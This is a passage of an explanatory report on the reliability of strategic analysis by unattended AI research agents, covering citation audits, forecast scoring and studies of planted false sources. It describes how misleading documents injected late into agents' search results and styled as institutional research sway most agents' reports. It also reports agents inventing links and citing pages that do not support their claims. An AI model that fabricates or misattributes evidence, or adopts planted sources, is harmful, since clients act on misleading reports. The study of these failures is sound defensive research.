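# How reliable is strategic analysis produced by unattended AI agents?

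## What is an unattended analytical agent, and what would make its analysis reliable?

An AI agent is a large language model that works in a loop with tools such as a search engine, a web browser and a program that runs code. The model picks an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks the next action. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) defines a research agent as autonomous when the system, rather than a person, selects the next step. The most common commercial form is the deep research agent, offered by OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, which searches the web repeatedly, reads what it finds and writes a report with citations. *Characterizing Deep Research* (Java, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "deep research" for work that typically takes at least ten search queries and twenty passages of text.

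An agent is unattended when it has no human checkpoints, which are points where a person must inspect the work before the agent continues or the report goes out. Strategic analysis explains what governments or companies are doing, forecasts what they will do next and advises a client how to respond. The lack of checkpoints matters a good deal in this work because much of what the client pays for is judgement that nobody can look up.

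Suppose a manufacturer depends on a mineral that comes mostly from one country. The manufacturer asks an agent whether that country will restrict exports of the mineral within twelve months, and whether to stockpile it.

### From the question to the report

The agent begins by planning to find the current export rules, collect trade figures, read ministers' announcements and look at how the country behaved in earlier disputes. It then searches, opens pages, takes notes and revises the plan based on its notes. It may write and run a short program for the trade figures. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) models the process as repeated rounds of planning, searching and summarising, and treats the final report as the last summary.

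Limited working memory affects all of this. A model can use only the text in its context window, which engineers measure in tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes an effect called context rot, in which the model recalls any given part of the text less accurately as the window fills. This happens in all models, though accuracy declines more gradually in some. Developers therefore repeatedly remove material from the window, and Anthropic describes three ways of doing so. Compaction replaces the contents with a summary, clearing drops old search results but keeps a record that the search took place, and memory consists of notes that the agent writes to storage outside the window. Each method can lose information. For example, a decree on the mineral might apply only to unprocessed ore. The agent's first notes might include that limit,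 but the summary three rounds later might omit it, and a reader of the final report would have no way to notice.

On larger jobs, agents also pass work to one another. In Anthropic's June 2025 account of its own research system, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes at length, a lead agent plans the work and starts several sub-agents that search in parallel, each with its own context window. A sub-agent may go through tens of thousands of tokens and pass back a summary of one or two thousand, according to Agentic AI's *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a third-party digest of the company's engineering posts. The lead agent can therefore write about the decree without having read it. A separate citation agent then adds sources to the findings. Because the sources are added afterwards, a sentence can end up citing a page that contributed little to it.

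A person could step in at several points. Reading the plan takes a minute and would expose an agent that had dropped "within twelve months" from the question, an error that Zhan and colleagues class under failures of intent. Opening the pages behind the notes would expose claims that no retrieved source supports. Comparing the notes with the search results would reveal relevant evidence that the agent had found and ignored. Checking early is more useful than checking late because errors can propagate, the remaining type of error in their scheme. If a sub-agent wrongly reports that the country banned exports ten years ago, the lead agent may search for the reasons for the ban, treat it as a precedent in the forecast and size the stockpile to match. On 100 tasks that Zhan and colleagues selected for provoking errors, between 0.2 and 1.8 percent of five agents' planned steps rested on an earlier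 false claim. That share is small, but it doesn't reflect how much of the later work depended on each of those steps.

### A pipeline without checkpoints

MASX AI, a geopolitical forecasting service, is an example of the whole chain running unattended. Its maker describes the system in a self-published technical reference for investors, MASX AI (2026), which is evidence of how the system is built, not of how well it works. The only human involvement the reference lists is the review of draft LinkedIn posts.

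The first half of the system takes in thousands of news articles a day from more than 200 sources, removes duplicates and groups the articles by event. Each group must contain at least three articles from at least two independent sources. Articles with heavily overlapping text count as one source, so that a wire story printed in ten newspapers is not counted as ten confirmations. The software then scores each event on factors including volume, recency and diversity of sources, and language models from two companies judge whether the event matters.

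The second half turns an event, such as a new licensing rule for the mineral, into a forecast. The system selects up to five "doctrines" from a library of 35 that ranges from *The Art of War* to *Currency Wars*, retrieves passages from each, and has a model use them to interpret the event. Another model writes yes-or-no questions that fall due in 14, 30 or 90 days, which would exclude the manufacturer's twelve-month question. Each question comes with a base rate, which is how often the same kind of event happened in comparable past cases. A forecasting model then uses calculation tools to produce a probability, an advisor model writes recommendations, and the system sends out a newsletter.

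Automatic checks take the place of an editor. Each forecast goes through eight, which mostly concern its form, such as whether the probability is below 5 or above 95 percent, whether the uncertainty range is suspiciously narrow, and whether the notes mention a calculation tool. A forecast can fail four of the eight and still be issued. The software also repairs some of what it flags. If it classes a forecast as ungrounded, it moves the probability 30 percent of the way towards the base rate, so a forecast of 60 percent with a base rate of 10 percent becomes 45 percent. The new number may well be safer, but it isn't based on any new evidence about the mineral.

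Nobody yet knows how accurate the results are. The investor reference states that every resolved forecast makes the system measurably more accurate, but *Multi Agent Doctrine Synthesis for Autonomous Geopolitical Forecasting, The MASX AI Methodology* (2026), a preprint from the same maker and the same month, describes the accuracy advantage as theoretical until enough forecasts have come due. Two of the three channels through which past results are meant to improve later forecasts were not yet active. Another difficulty is that the track record will itself depend on an unattended step. When a forecast falls due, a language model searches the web and decides whether the event took place. This model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is also one of the two that make the forecasts.

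### Five kinds of conclusion

A finished report on the mineral would mix statements of very different standing, often within one paragraph.

| Kind of conclusion | Example from the mineral report | What would show it to be right or wrong | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited fact | The country has required export licences for the ore since March. | The cited page, then the decree itself | At once |
| Computed finding | The country produced 62 percent of the world's ore last year. | A second run of the code, and a check of the data | At once |
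| Explanatory hypothesis | The government wants to force foreign firms to build processing plants there. | Evidence that fits this explanation and not its rivals | Partly now, perhaps never fully |
| Forecast | The chance of new export restrictions within twelve months is 35 percent. | The outcome, together with the outcomes of many other forecasts | After twelve months, and longer for the record |
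| Recommendation | Buy six months' supply now. | The forecast, the costs and the company's other options | Mostly now |

A cited fact is reliable only if the cited page contains it, which is called citation support, and the page itself is correct. If a newspaper misread the decree, a report that cited it accurately would have citation support but still be wrong. Similarly, code that counts raw ore but leaves out refined metal will return the same 62 percent on every run, and the figure will still mislead a manufacturer that buys refined metal.

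The explanatory hypothesis is a synthesis statement, meaning that it combines several findings into an explanation that no single source or calculation establishes. Testing it requires comparing it with a rival explanation, such as that the government wants revenue. A government that wants processing plants would probably exempt refined metal from the licences and perhaps subsidise construction, while one that wants revenue would more likely tax ore and metal alike. The licensing rule alone is consistent with both motives, and the real one may stay unclear for decades.

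Forecasts are hard to judge even though they have a due date. Whether the restrictions come doesn't show whether a forecast of 35 percent was right. The forecast question should also name in advance the measures that count as a "restriction" (a ban, a quota or an export tax, say) and the date by which one must be in force. Otherwise, people might disagree about whether a slowdown in issuing licences counts. MASX AI's software usefully blocks 36 vague phrases, including "tensions increase", from its forecast questions.

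To judge the recommendation, suppose a stockpile costs the manufacturer an extra $1 million, and restrictions would cost it $4 million in lost production without one. Buying pays off on average once the probability of restrictions exceeds 25 percent. At 35 percent the advice to buy is sound, even if no restrictions are imposed that year and the manufacturer has spent the $1 million for nothing. Any error in the forecast carries over to the advice. MASX AI's advisor reports a "cost of inaction", which is the odds of the event after a 30-day delay divided by the odds now. This ratio leaves out the costs of the stockpile and of lost production, so the manufacturer could not use it to decide whether to buy.

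### Reliability and how to score it

An agent that is right most of the time may still be unreliable for a client who needs one answer. A run is one complete execution of an agent on a task, and the manufacturer will usually see only one. If five runs on the same question gave probabilities of 10, 20, 35, 40 and 60 percent, the first two would count against the stockpile and the other three for it, so the company's decision would depend on which run it received. Reliability therefore includes giving the same answer when the task is repeated, which researchers at Princeton have measured in agents separately from accuracy. It also includes resistance to bad inputs. A planted article or an outdated table should either leave the conclusion unchanged or produce a visible warning. Finally, the agent's stated confidence should match how often it has been right.

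Calibration is the name for that match. If an agent is well calibrated, then about 70 percent of the events to which it gives a 70 percent probability take place. The usual score for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose the agent gave the manufacturer three forecasts last year: 80 percent that the government would renew a mining permit, which it did; 30 percent that dockworkers would strike, which they did not; and 60 percent that a new mine would open, which it did not.

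- Permit: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- Strike: (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09
- Mine: (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36

The sum is 0.49, and dividing it by three gives a score of about 0.16. Answering 50 percent to every question would have scored 0.25. An agent that leaned the same way on all three questions but more confidently, at 95, 5 and 90 percent, would have scored 0.27. That is worse than answering 50 percent every time, because squaring the errors gives a confident miss much more weight.

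The Brier score measures both calibration and discrimination, although *Multi Agent Doctrine Synthesis for Autonomous Geopolitical Forecasting, The MASX AI Methodology* introduces it as a measure of calibration before breaking it down into its parts. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. If export restrictions follow one in ten licensing rules, an agent that answers 10 percent every time is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't help separate the dangerous cases from the harmless ones. Its Brier score would be 0.09, which looks better than 0.16 only because questions about rare events are easier to score well on. Scores are comparable when the forecasters answered the same questions, as in the contests where AI systems now come close to superforecasters, people whose measured records place them among the most accurate forecasters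 of world events.

Measuring calibration takes many resolved forecasts. MASX AI's software starts to compute it after ten, which it sorts into ten probability bands. That averages one forecast per band, and one outcome cannot show whether events given a 35 percent chance happen 35 percent of the time.

### The standard for human analysts

The US government already has a written standard for human strategic analysis, Intelligence Community Directive 203. McMahon (2024) traces it to the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which followed the commissions on the September 11 attacks and on weapons of mass destruction. The act required the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to put someone in charge of the integrity of finished analysis. The directive's current text, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), replaced a 2007 version, and later technical amendments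 added yearly training for analysts and a more independent ombuds office for complaints. The directive was still on ODNI's official list in July 2026.

It requires analysis to be objective, politically independent, timely and based on all available sources, and it adds nine standards of tradecraft. Several apply directly to the mineral report. Analysts should describe the quality of their sources, including their age, access, motives and the possibility of deception. For example, a mining ministry that talks about its own export plans may be bluffing. Analysts should separate evidence from assumptions and judgements, state any assumption the argument depends on, and explain what follows if it is false. They should also assess plausible alternative hypotheses and name indicators that would change the assessment. The requirement to use all available sources is hard for agents to meet. Java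 and colleagues worked out the minimal set of searches that each of their test questions required, and the best agent they tested, OpenAI's, covered 66 percent of it.

On uncertainty the directive keeps two things apart. Likelihood concerns the event, and confidence concerns the basis for the judgement, so an analyst who writes "high confidence" may not put a likelihood in the same sentence. For likelihood it prescribes two sets of words, and it strongly encourages analysts not to mix them:

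| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

On this scale, "unlikely" covers both a 35 percent chance of export restrictions, at which the manufacturer should buy, and a 21 percent chance, at which it should not. A number is therefore more useful to the company than a word, provided that the agent's record justifies the extra precision. The scheme does not cover recommendations, since US intelligence agencies do not recommend policy. Under the directive, analysts need only address the implications of what they report.

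Following most of these standards leaves visible signs in the text, and a language model can easily produce those signs. MASX AI's forecaster must fill in fields for contradictions, disconfirming evidence and events that would trigger an update, much as the directive calls for alternatives and indicators. A completed field does not show that the evidence in it affected the probability. Human analysts can also follow the standards only in form, which is one reason the directive comes with a system of review. The head of each agency must run a programme that evaluates finished products against the standards, and ODNI conducts its own reviews and reports the findings to Congress. These evaluations sometimes lapse. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that US Cyber Command, which had held them voluntarily, stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and planned to resume them only in the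 2023 fiscal year.

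## Do the cited sources support what the report says?

Cited facts are the easiest part of a strategic report to check, because the evidence is one click away. Suppose the mineral report states that the country has required export licences for both ore and refined metal since March, and links to a newspaper article. The citation can fail in four ways:

- The link doesn't exist. The address leads nowhere, and perhaps it never did.
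- The page is off the subject. It covers a mining strike in another country.
- The page is on the subject but doesn't support the sentence. It describes the new licences and never mentions refined metal.
- The sentence misrepresents the page. The article adds that the ministry has exempted existing customers, and the report leaves this out.

Software can test whether a link opens, but judging whether a sentence represents its source fairly takes someone who reads the whole page and knows how the client will use the sentence. Most published audits don't do this. A citation can also pass all four tests and still mislead if the page itself is false.

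### How an audit works

*DeepTRACE*, by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, describes one way to audit a whole report. A language model splits the report into statements and marks those relevant to the question. A tool then tries to download the text of every listed source. Paywalls or dead links prevented this for roughly 15 percent of the pages, and the researchers left those pages out of any calculation that needed the text.

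They next fill in two grids, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. One grid records which sources each statement cites. The other records which sources support it, and here a language model judges every pair, including pairs that the report never linked. Laid on top of each other, the grids for four statements in the mineral report might look like this:

| Statement | Decree | Newspaper | Trade statistics | Consultant's blog |
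|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exporters have needed licences since March. | cited, supports | supports | – | – |
| The licences cover refined metal. | – | cited | – | – |
| Exports fell 8 percent in the spring. | – | – | cited, supports | supports |
| The country supplies half of Europe's imports. | – | – | supports | cited |

Citation accuracy is the share of citations that lead to a supporting page, here two out of four, or 50 percent. A statement is unsupported if no listed source supports it. Only the statement about refined metal is unsupported, so the rate is 25 percent. Citation thoroughness is the share of supporting pairs that the report cites, here two out of five, or 40 percent. The statement about Europe's imports lowers citation accuracy but doesn't count as unsupported, because its evidence is in a listed source other than the one cited.

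All these rates depend on a model's judgements of whether a source supports a claim. The audit needed about 80,000 judgements, too many for people to make. People also judged 100 of the same cases, and the correlation between their labels and the model's was 0.62, which the researchers call moderate agreement. Percentages from such an audit can therefore show large differences between systems, but they are a poor way to rank systems that are a few points apart.

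### Links that lead nowhere

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested only whether links exist. They took the answers of ten models and agents to 100 research questions, and put expert questions from 32 fields to three more models. Their software requested each address and looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. An archived copy showed that a dead link had once worked. If there was no copy, they classed the link as hallucinated, meaning it probably never existed.

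By this measure, the ten systems invented between 3 and 13 percent of their links, and between 5 and 18 percent of their links did not open. Google's deep research agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the highest rates of both and cited the most links, 113 per question. OpenAI's agent cited 41 links per question and invented 3.5 percent of them. Among the 32 fields, business had the fewest dead links. The invented share is a rough estimate. A real page that the archive never copied would count as invented, which pushes the figure up, although Rao and colleagues call it a lower bound.

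This problem is easy to remedy. The researchers gave three models a small link-checking tool and let them correct their own answers. The share of confirmed dead links fell below 1 percent for each model, including a drop from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1. The tool could not determine whether 10 to 20 percent of links worked, mostly because sites block automated visitors, and a much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged. Still, an unattended agent that delivers many invented links today probably lacks a check that its developer could easily have added. The invented references found in consultancy reports probably also got through for lack of such a check.

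### Working links to the wrong evidence

A citation can link to a real paper that does not support the claim. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) audited 4,863 citations by biomedical research agents and found that only 0.7 percent failed to resolve. Of those that resolved, 15.9 percent led to a paper that did not support the claim, though a judge from a different model family put the figure at 10.6 percent. One agent wrote that a vaccine's efficacy had stayed at about 91 percent and cited an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The efficacy figure was roughly right, and the agent had named the correct trial in its text. A claim can therefore be true even if the cited paper does not support it, but the reader cannot tell from the citation whether it is.

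The audit by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues covered commercial products as they stood on 27 August 2025. *DeepTRACE*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, used 303 questions. Of these, 168 were debate questions, such as why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels, and 135 came from experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine. The main deep research products scored as follows:

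| Product | Citation accuracy | Unsupported statements | One-sided answers to debate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 79.1% | 12.5% | 54.7% |
| You.com deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% | 63.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% | 94.8% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% | 63.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% | 80.1% |

The researchers summarise citation accuracy as 40 to 80 percent, but a second You.com agent scored 39 percent and GPT-5 with ordinary web search scored 31 percent.

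The figures for unsupported statements are less trustworthy, because the table may contain an error. Perplexity's 97.5 percent would mean that nearly all its accurate citations were attached to statements irrelevant to the question. In three of the seven columns of the full results, the share of relevant statements and the share of unsupported statements also add up to exactly 100 percent, though the definitions don't require this.

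When the researchers framed the same debate first for and then against a proposition, GPT-5 Deep Research gave one-sided answers in opposite directions. An answer counted as one-sided if it had no statements for the proposition or none against it. Every citation in such an answer could still be accurate. A manufacturer that asks why the country will restrict exports might receive a well-sourced list of reasons to expect restrictions, but no reasons to doubt them.

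Market analysis is closer to what a strategic client buys. In *LiveResearchBench*, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025) counted invalid links, irrelevant pages and unsupported claims separately in market analysis reports. GPT-5's reports averaged 11 invalid links, 10 irrelevant pages and 44 unsupported claims. Grok-4 Deep Research had fewer bad links but 62 unsupported claims, and Open Deep Research, an open-source system running on GPT-5, had 68. These figures count failed claim–source pairs, so a sentence with five citations can add five errors, and the totals can't be converted into a share of sentences.

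### Support rates across 14 models

The broadest comparison is *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the accounting and consulting firm PwC. They had 14 models use the same kind of web-search agent to write cited reports on questions from a pool of 130. They then scored each citation on whether the link worked, whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 percent of links worked and at least 80 percent of pages were relevant, but only 39 to 77 percent of citations supported the facts.

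Claude Opus 4.5 did best at 77 percent, followed by Claude Haiku 4.5 at 69 percent. GPT-5.2 scored 59 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 49 percent and GPT-5 Mini 39 percent. Newer versions sometimes did worse than older ones. GPT-5.4 scored 48 percent, below GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54 percent, far below Claude Opus 4.5. The three open-source models often failed to produce a report with citations.

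Onweller and colleagues call the last measure factual accuracy, but it measures citation support. Even a true claim fails if the cited page doesn't contain it or if the judging model is uncertain about it. Two design choices may also have lowered the scores. When several sentences precede a single citation, the software applies the citation to all of them, so an agent's own inference can count as an unsupported claim. The relevance judge was given only 5,000 characters of each page, and if the support judge had the same limit, it would have missed evidence further down. But the gap between relevance and support is probably too wide for these choices to explain all of it.

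### Does more searching help?

One would expect an agent that searches longer to cite better. To test this, Onweller and colleagues took two models and changed only the maximum number of tool calls, meaning the searches and page visits an agent may make before it writes. Citation support fell as the limit rose:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
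| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The reported drop averaged about 42 percentage points, with GPT-5.4 losing 62 and Claude Opus 4.6 losing 22. The shares of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92 percent throughout, so the agents kept finding suitable pages but got worse at reporting what was on them.

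Because each model is compared with itself, differences between models cannot explain the decline. But the paper does not state how many reports each row is based on, and the samples may be small. Claude's scores at ten calls, for example, are exactly what 39 citations would produce. The drop to 16.7 percent in GPT-5.4's last row could be partly due to chance, though the overall direction is the same in both models.

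The test also measures the share of citations that are supported, not the number. If Claude's report had ten citations after two tool calls and fifty after 150, the first would contain 8 supported citations and the second 29. The client would learn more from the second report, but would have 21 unsupported citations to find instead of 2. Longer reports may also contain more specific claims, which are harder to support than general ones. The researchers attribute the decline to information overload, and the results are consistent with that explanation but don't rule out others.

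### Where the errors enter

Commercial agents don't show their intermediate steps, so the best evidence on the cause comes from open-source systems. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced faulty sentences backwards through three such systems. At each step, they checked whether the text an agent received supported the sentence it wrote, and whether the agent passed on the right citations. If both were true, they moved back to the agent that had supplied the text.

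Citation recall, the share of sentences needing a citation that have a supporting one, was 59 percent for Nvidia's AI-Q, 29 percent for MS-Agent and 7 percent for TrajectoryKit. TrajectoryKit runs on a much smaller model and often attached an invented statistic to a real source. In AI-Q, the lead agent that assembles the report introduced 85 percent of the errors. About 30 percent of that agent's errors were claims that its inputs did not support, and the rest were lost or incomplete citations.

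Components that handled one page at a time did much better. AI-Q's extracts from single pages were faulty in 4 percent of cases, compared with 62 percent for its summaries of all the pages returned by a search. An extract counted as faulty if it had lost context it needed, which comes close to testing whether it represented the page fairly.

These findings suggest that the writing agent should see more of the original text. When Hirsch and colleagues replaced the notes that AI-Q's lead agent received with extracts from the cited pages, the share of citations that supported their sentences rose from 88 to 94 percent. Recall rose by 5 points, but each figure has a standard error of about 4 points, so that gain could be chance. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) reports a similar effect in a small model, where citation support rose from 45 to 58 percent when the model saw more of each source.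 Support was also 58 percent when the researchers supplied the correct sources.

### Models of late 2026

Newer models are clearly better at the narrow task of quoting sources accurately. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) measured how often models backed clinical claims with a quotation that passed a word-for-word check. Claude Opus 5 did so for 98 percent of its claims and Gemini 3.8 Flash for all of them, compared with 50 percent for the older Claude Haiku 4.5. A genuine quotation makes a claim much quicker to check, but it may not support the claim.

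*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared complete reports from nine systems on 40 tasks in November. On a scale of 0 to 100 for the quality of sources and support, ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-6 scored 86, Kimi K3 77, Claude Opus 5 70, Gemini 3.7 Flash 46 and Qwen 3.8 Max 40. These are rubric scores, not percentages of citations that had support. They are also not very reliable, because the automated judge agreed with a human reviewer about which of two reports had better evidence in only 59 percent of 80 pairs, its lowest agreement on any of the five qualities assessed.

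This newer group still makes the same kinds of errors. Gemini's report on removing alcohol from wine gave operating temperatures for one technology and cited a study of another. The link worked and the page was on topic, so only a reader who opened the study would have noticed the mismatch. GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 may well support more of their claims than the models that Onweller and colleagues tested, but a rubric score cannot show how many more.

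### From citations to a conclusion

Suppose the mineral report has 120 cited sentences, of which 75 percent have support, a rate near the top of the range across the 14 models. That leaves 30 sentences without support. The forecast of new restrictions rests on four sentences: the licensing rule took effect in March, the country cut exports in two earlier disputes, the ruling party has promised processing plants, and an election is due within the year. If errors are independent, the chance that all four have support is

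0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32

So the odds are about two to one that the cited pages fail to support at least one of the forecast's four premises. With a support rate of 39 percent, the chance that all four are supported falls to 2 percent. To raise that chance to 90 percent, the report would need a support rate above 97 percent. The forecast may still hold if one premise lacks support, especially if the premise is true and only the citation is wrong.

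Errors probably cluster, because one misread page or one sub-agent's faulty notes can spoil several sentences. Suppose half the report's sections have a support rate of 95 percent and the other half 55 percent, which still averages 75. If all four sentences come from the same section, the chance that all have support is

½ × (0.95⁴ + 0.55⁴) ≈ 0.45

In the extreme case, a quarter of the sections have no support and the rest are fully supported, so the chance that four sentences from the same section are all supported rises to 75 percent. Clustering does not help a conclusion that draws on different parts of the report, as strategic conclusions often do. If three of twelve sections have no support and the four sentences come from four different sections, the chance is (9/12) × (8/11) × (7/10) × (6/9), or about 25 percent, which is lower than if the errors were independent.

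Clustering also affects how much a client learns from a spot check. Suppose the manufacturer opens one of the four cited pages and finds that it supports the sentence. If errors are independent, the chance that the other three also have support is 42 percent, the same as before the check. If all four come from one section of the half-good, half-poor report, the chance is 60 percent.

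## Can an agent recognise a false or planted source?

Even a page that supports the sentence citing it may be mistaken, out of date or planted to mislead. Suppose the agent working on the mineral question finds a page stating that the ministry will ban exports of refined metal in January. Whether the manufacturer should believe this depends on five things:

- Origin: who first made the claim. The page may have copied a trade newsletter that quoted an official.
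- Access: whether that person could know. An official may have seen a draft decree, while a metals trader is probably guessing.
- Interest: what the person gains if others believe it. A trader who holds stocks of the metal profits from talk of a ban, and the ministry may want to frighten foreign buyers into building plants.
- Date: whether the claim still holds. The government may have dropped a plan that it announced last spring.
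- Independence: whether other pages that agree learned it separately or from the same person.

A page rarely contains enough information to answer these questions. The agent has to search for the answers elsewhere, and the client hasn't asked it to.

### One false document

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents fail to recognise false sources. For each of 100 research tasks, a language model invented a specific false conclusion. The study's system, MisKnow-Agent, then generated supporting papers, news articles, blogs or social media posts and attributed them to invented institutions of high, medium or low standing. For a chemistry task, the documents described a nonexistent software feature and reported that 92 percent of research groups in the field had adopted it.

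The researchers checked all 100 conclusions against primary sources, official records or peer-reviewed literature, and confirmed that each was false. They also used five models with web search to assess every document, and kept only those that all five classified as misleading. After a further manual screening, 5,933 documents remained.

The researchers then added documents to the search results of two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three different models. A report counted as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed it, not if it merely mentioned or refuted it. No report adopted the false conclusion without an added document, but an average of 54.7 percent did with one. Adding more documents made little difference, and the average peaked at 61.0 percent with three. A model scored the reports, and its scores matched those of human reviewers on 99.7 percent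 of 300 reports, so these figures are much more reliable than those from the citation audits.

Google's Gemini Deep Research adopted the false conclusion in 27 percent of reports when given one document and 54 percent when given three. The researchers couldn't alter its web search, so they supplied the documents as local sources. This could have raised the figures, because an agent may reasonably trust files from its user more than a web page.

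All these rates apply only when a false document is already available to the agent. They don't measure how often an agent on the open web comes across one.

### When it arrives and how it looks

Timing made the largest difference. With up to three documents per run, adoption averaged 40.5 percent when they appeared in the first search results and 44.2 percent when they appeared in later searches. It rose to 85.5 percent when they arrived after the last search, just before the agent wrote its report. An agent that meets a false claim early may still find other material that contradicts or displaces it. WebThinker's adoption rate was much lower than DeerFlow's at the earliest stage, at 28 against 53 percent, but slightly higher at the last. Its later searches probably protected it more than any judgement about the source did.

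The position of a document in the list of search results hardly mattered, but its apparent origin and format did:

| Presentation of the false document | Open-source agents | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| High-standing institution | 61.0% | 54% |
| Medium-standing institution | 57.7% | 46% |
| Low-standing institution | 46.2% | 8% |
| Research paper | 61.0% | 54% |
| Blog | 53.0% | 41% |
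| News article | 44.0% | 34% |
| Social media post | 37.5% | 28% |

Gemini was clearly influenced by who had published a document. But the institutions were invented, and the researchers instructed their generator to write equally well for all of them, so little more than a name and a web address distinguished those of higher standing. An agent that looked up the institution should have found no trace of it.

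### Flagged when asked, believed when not

The three models that ran the open-source agents were among the five that had called every document misleading. One of them, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, had written the documents, yet agents running on it adopted the false conclusion in 60 to 65 percent of reports.

The unanimous verdict shows that each model could recognise these particular documents as false when that was its task. During research, the task was to answer the client's question. By the time an agent writes its report, a false document may also have shrunk to one line in its notes, without the details that would have raised suspicion. The verdict is not a detection rate, because the researchers rewrote or discarded any document that a model accepted as real. It also doesn't show how many true documents the models would have flagged.

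Zhu and colleagues reduced adoption somewhat by telling DeerFlow to treat retrieved information as unverified until reliable evidence supported it. The rate fell from between 60 and 76 percent, depending on the model, to between 37 and 57 percent. With a second agent checking the finished report, it was between 20 and 58 percent.

### When the true answer takes more work

In strategic analysis, an agent often has to piece together the true answer, while a misleading page states an answer outright. *DRNoise* (2026) tests this situation with 100 tasks. One asks which supplier held a current safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No true document states the answer, so the agent must combine a vendor directory, certificate dates and delivery records. Two separate sets of records lead to the same supplier. The researchers ran every task with only the true documents,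 then again with one misleading document added, such as a short trade review that names the wrong supplier.

| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Solved tasks that switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
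| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

The last column covers only tasks that the same model had solved without the false document, so a lack of ability can't explain the switch. Qwen3-32B solved too few tasks for its smaller drop to mean much. MiroFlow, a different agent framework, also fell, from 70 to 22 percent, when running on GPT-5.4.

GPT-5.4 found at least one true record in every task, but it stopped searching sooner when the false document was present. It averaged 4.5 searches instead of 7.1 and collected a complete set of records in 16 tasks instead of 45. When the researchers gave it all the records together with the false document, it answered 91 of the 100 tasks correctly. Its main weakness was therefore that it stopped checking once it had an answer. This doesn't explain every failure, since in two of the runs the researchers examined closely, the agent gave the false answer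 after retrieving evidence against it.

A general instruction to verify evidence raised GPT-5.4's score with the false document from 12 to 28 correct answers. Telling it to distinguish summaries from underlying records raised the score to 67, but the researchers wrote those instructions with the false document in mind. The answer to a solved task changed to the false one 54 percent of the time even when the source was an anonymous forum post, compared with 83 percent for an official audit report and 84 percent for a trade review.

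The design makes the task unusually hard because only the false document states an answer. When the researchers replaced one set of records with a true report that stated the answer, GPT-5.4 got 63 tasks right instead of 12. The open web usually has such a page on well-covered subjects but often lacks one on a foreign ministry's plans, and the mineral report is closer to the harder version of the task.

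Agents reject irrelevant pages more easily than false ones. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) tested 12 search agents, all running on small or older models, on artificial pages with controlled quality. The agent DR-Tulu gave a wrong answer 34 percent of the time when every page was irrelevant, and 59 percent of the time when every page was relevant but false. Several agents also ignored obvious warning signs. Search-R1, for example, answered about as often and as accurately when every page came from a known fake-news domain and read like fake news. Those pages had true content, but the agent would have had no protection if the content had been false.

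Knowledge from training sometimes helped an agent answer correctly despite false sources. On questions about Wikipedia articles, GPT-5-mini got 60 percent right even when every page it saw was false. On questions too recent or obscure for the models to know the answer, accuracy fell almost to zero. Questions about a ministry's plans for next year fall into this second group. Newer versions of several of the tested models may be more careful, but they too lack knowledge of events after their training.

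### Five copies against two reports

A natural defence is to look for corroboration, which means confirmation by sources that did not get the claim from one another. The value of this can be calculated with Bayes' rule:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Suppose export restrictions follow one in ten licensing rules, so the odds before any news are 1 to 9. Suppose a report of planned restrictions appears in 50 percent of cases where restrictions follow and in 20 percent of cases where they don't. Each report then has a likelihood ratio of 2.5.

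Now compare two independent reports with five newspaper articles that all copied one press release:

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability of restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| No reports | 1 | 10% |
| Five copies of one press release | 2.5 | 22% |
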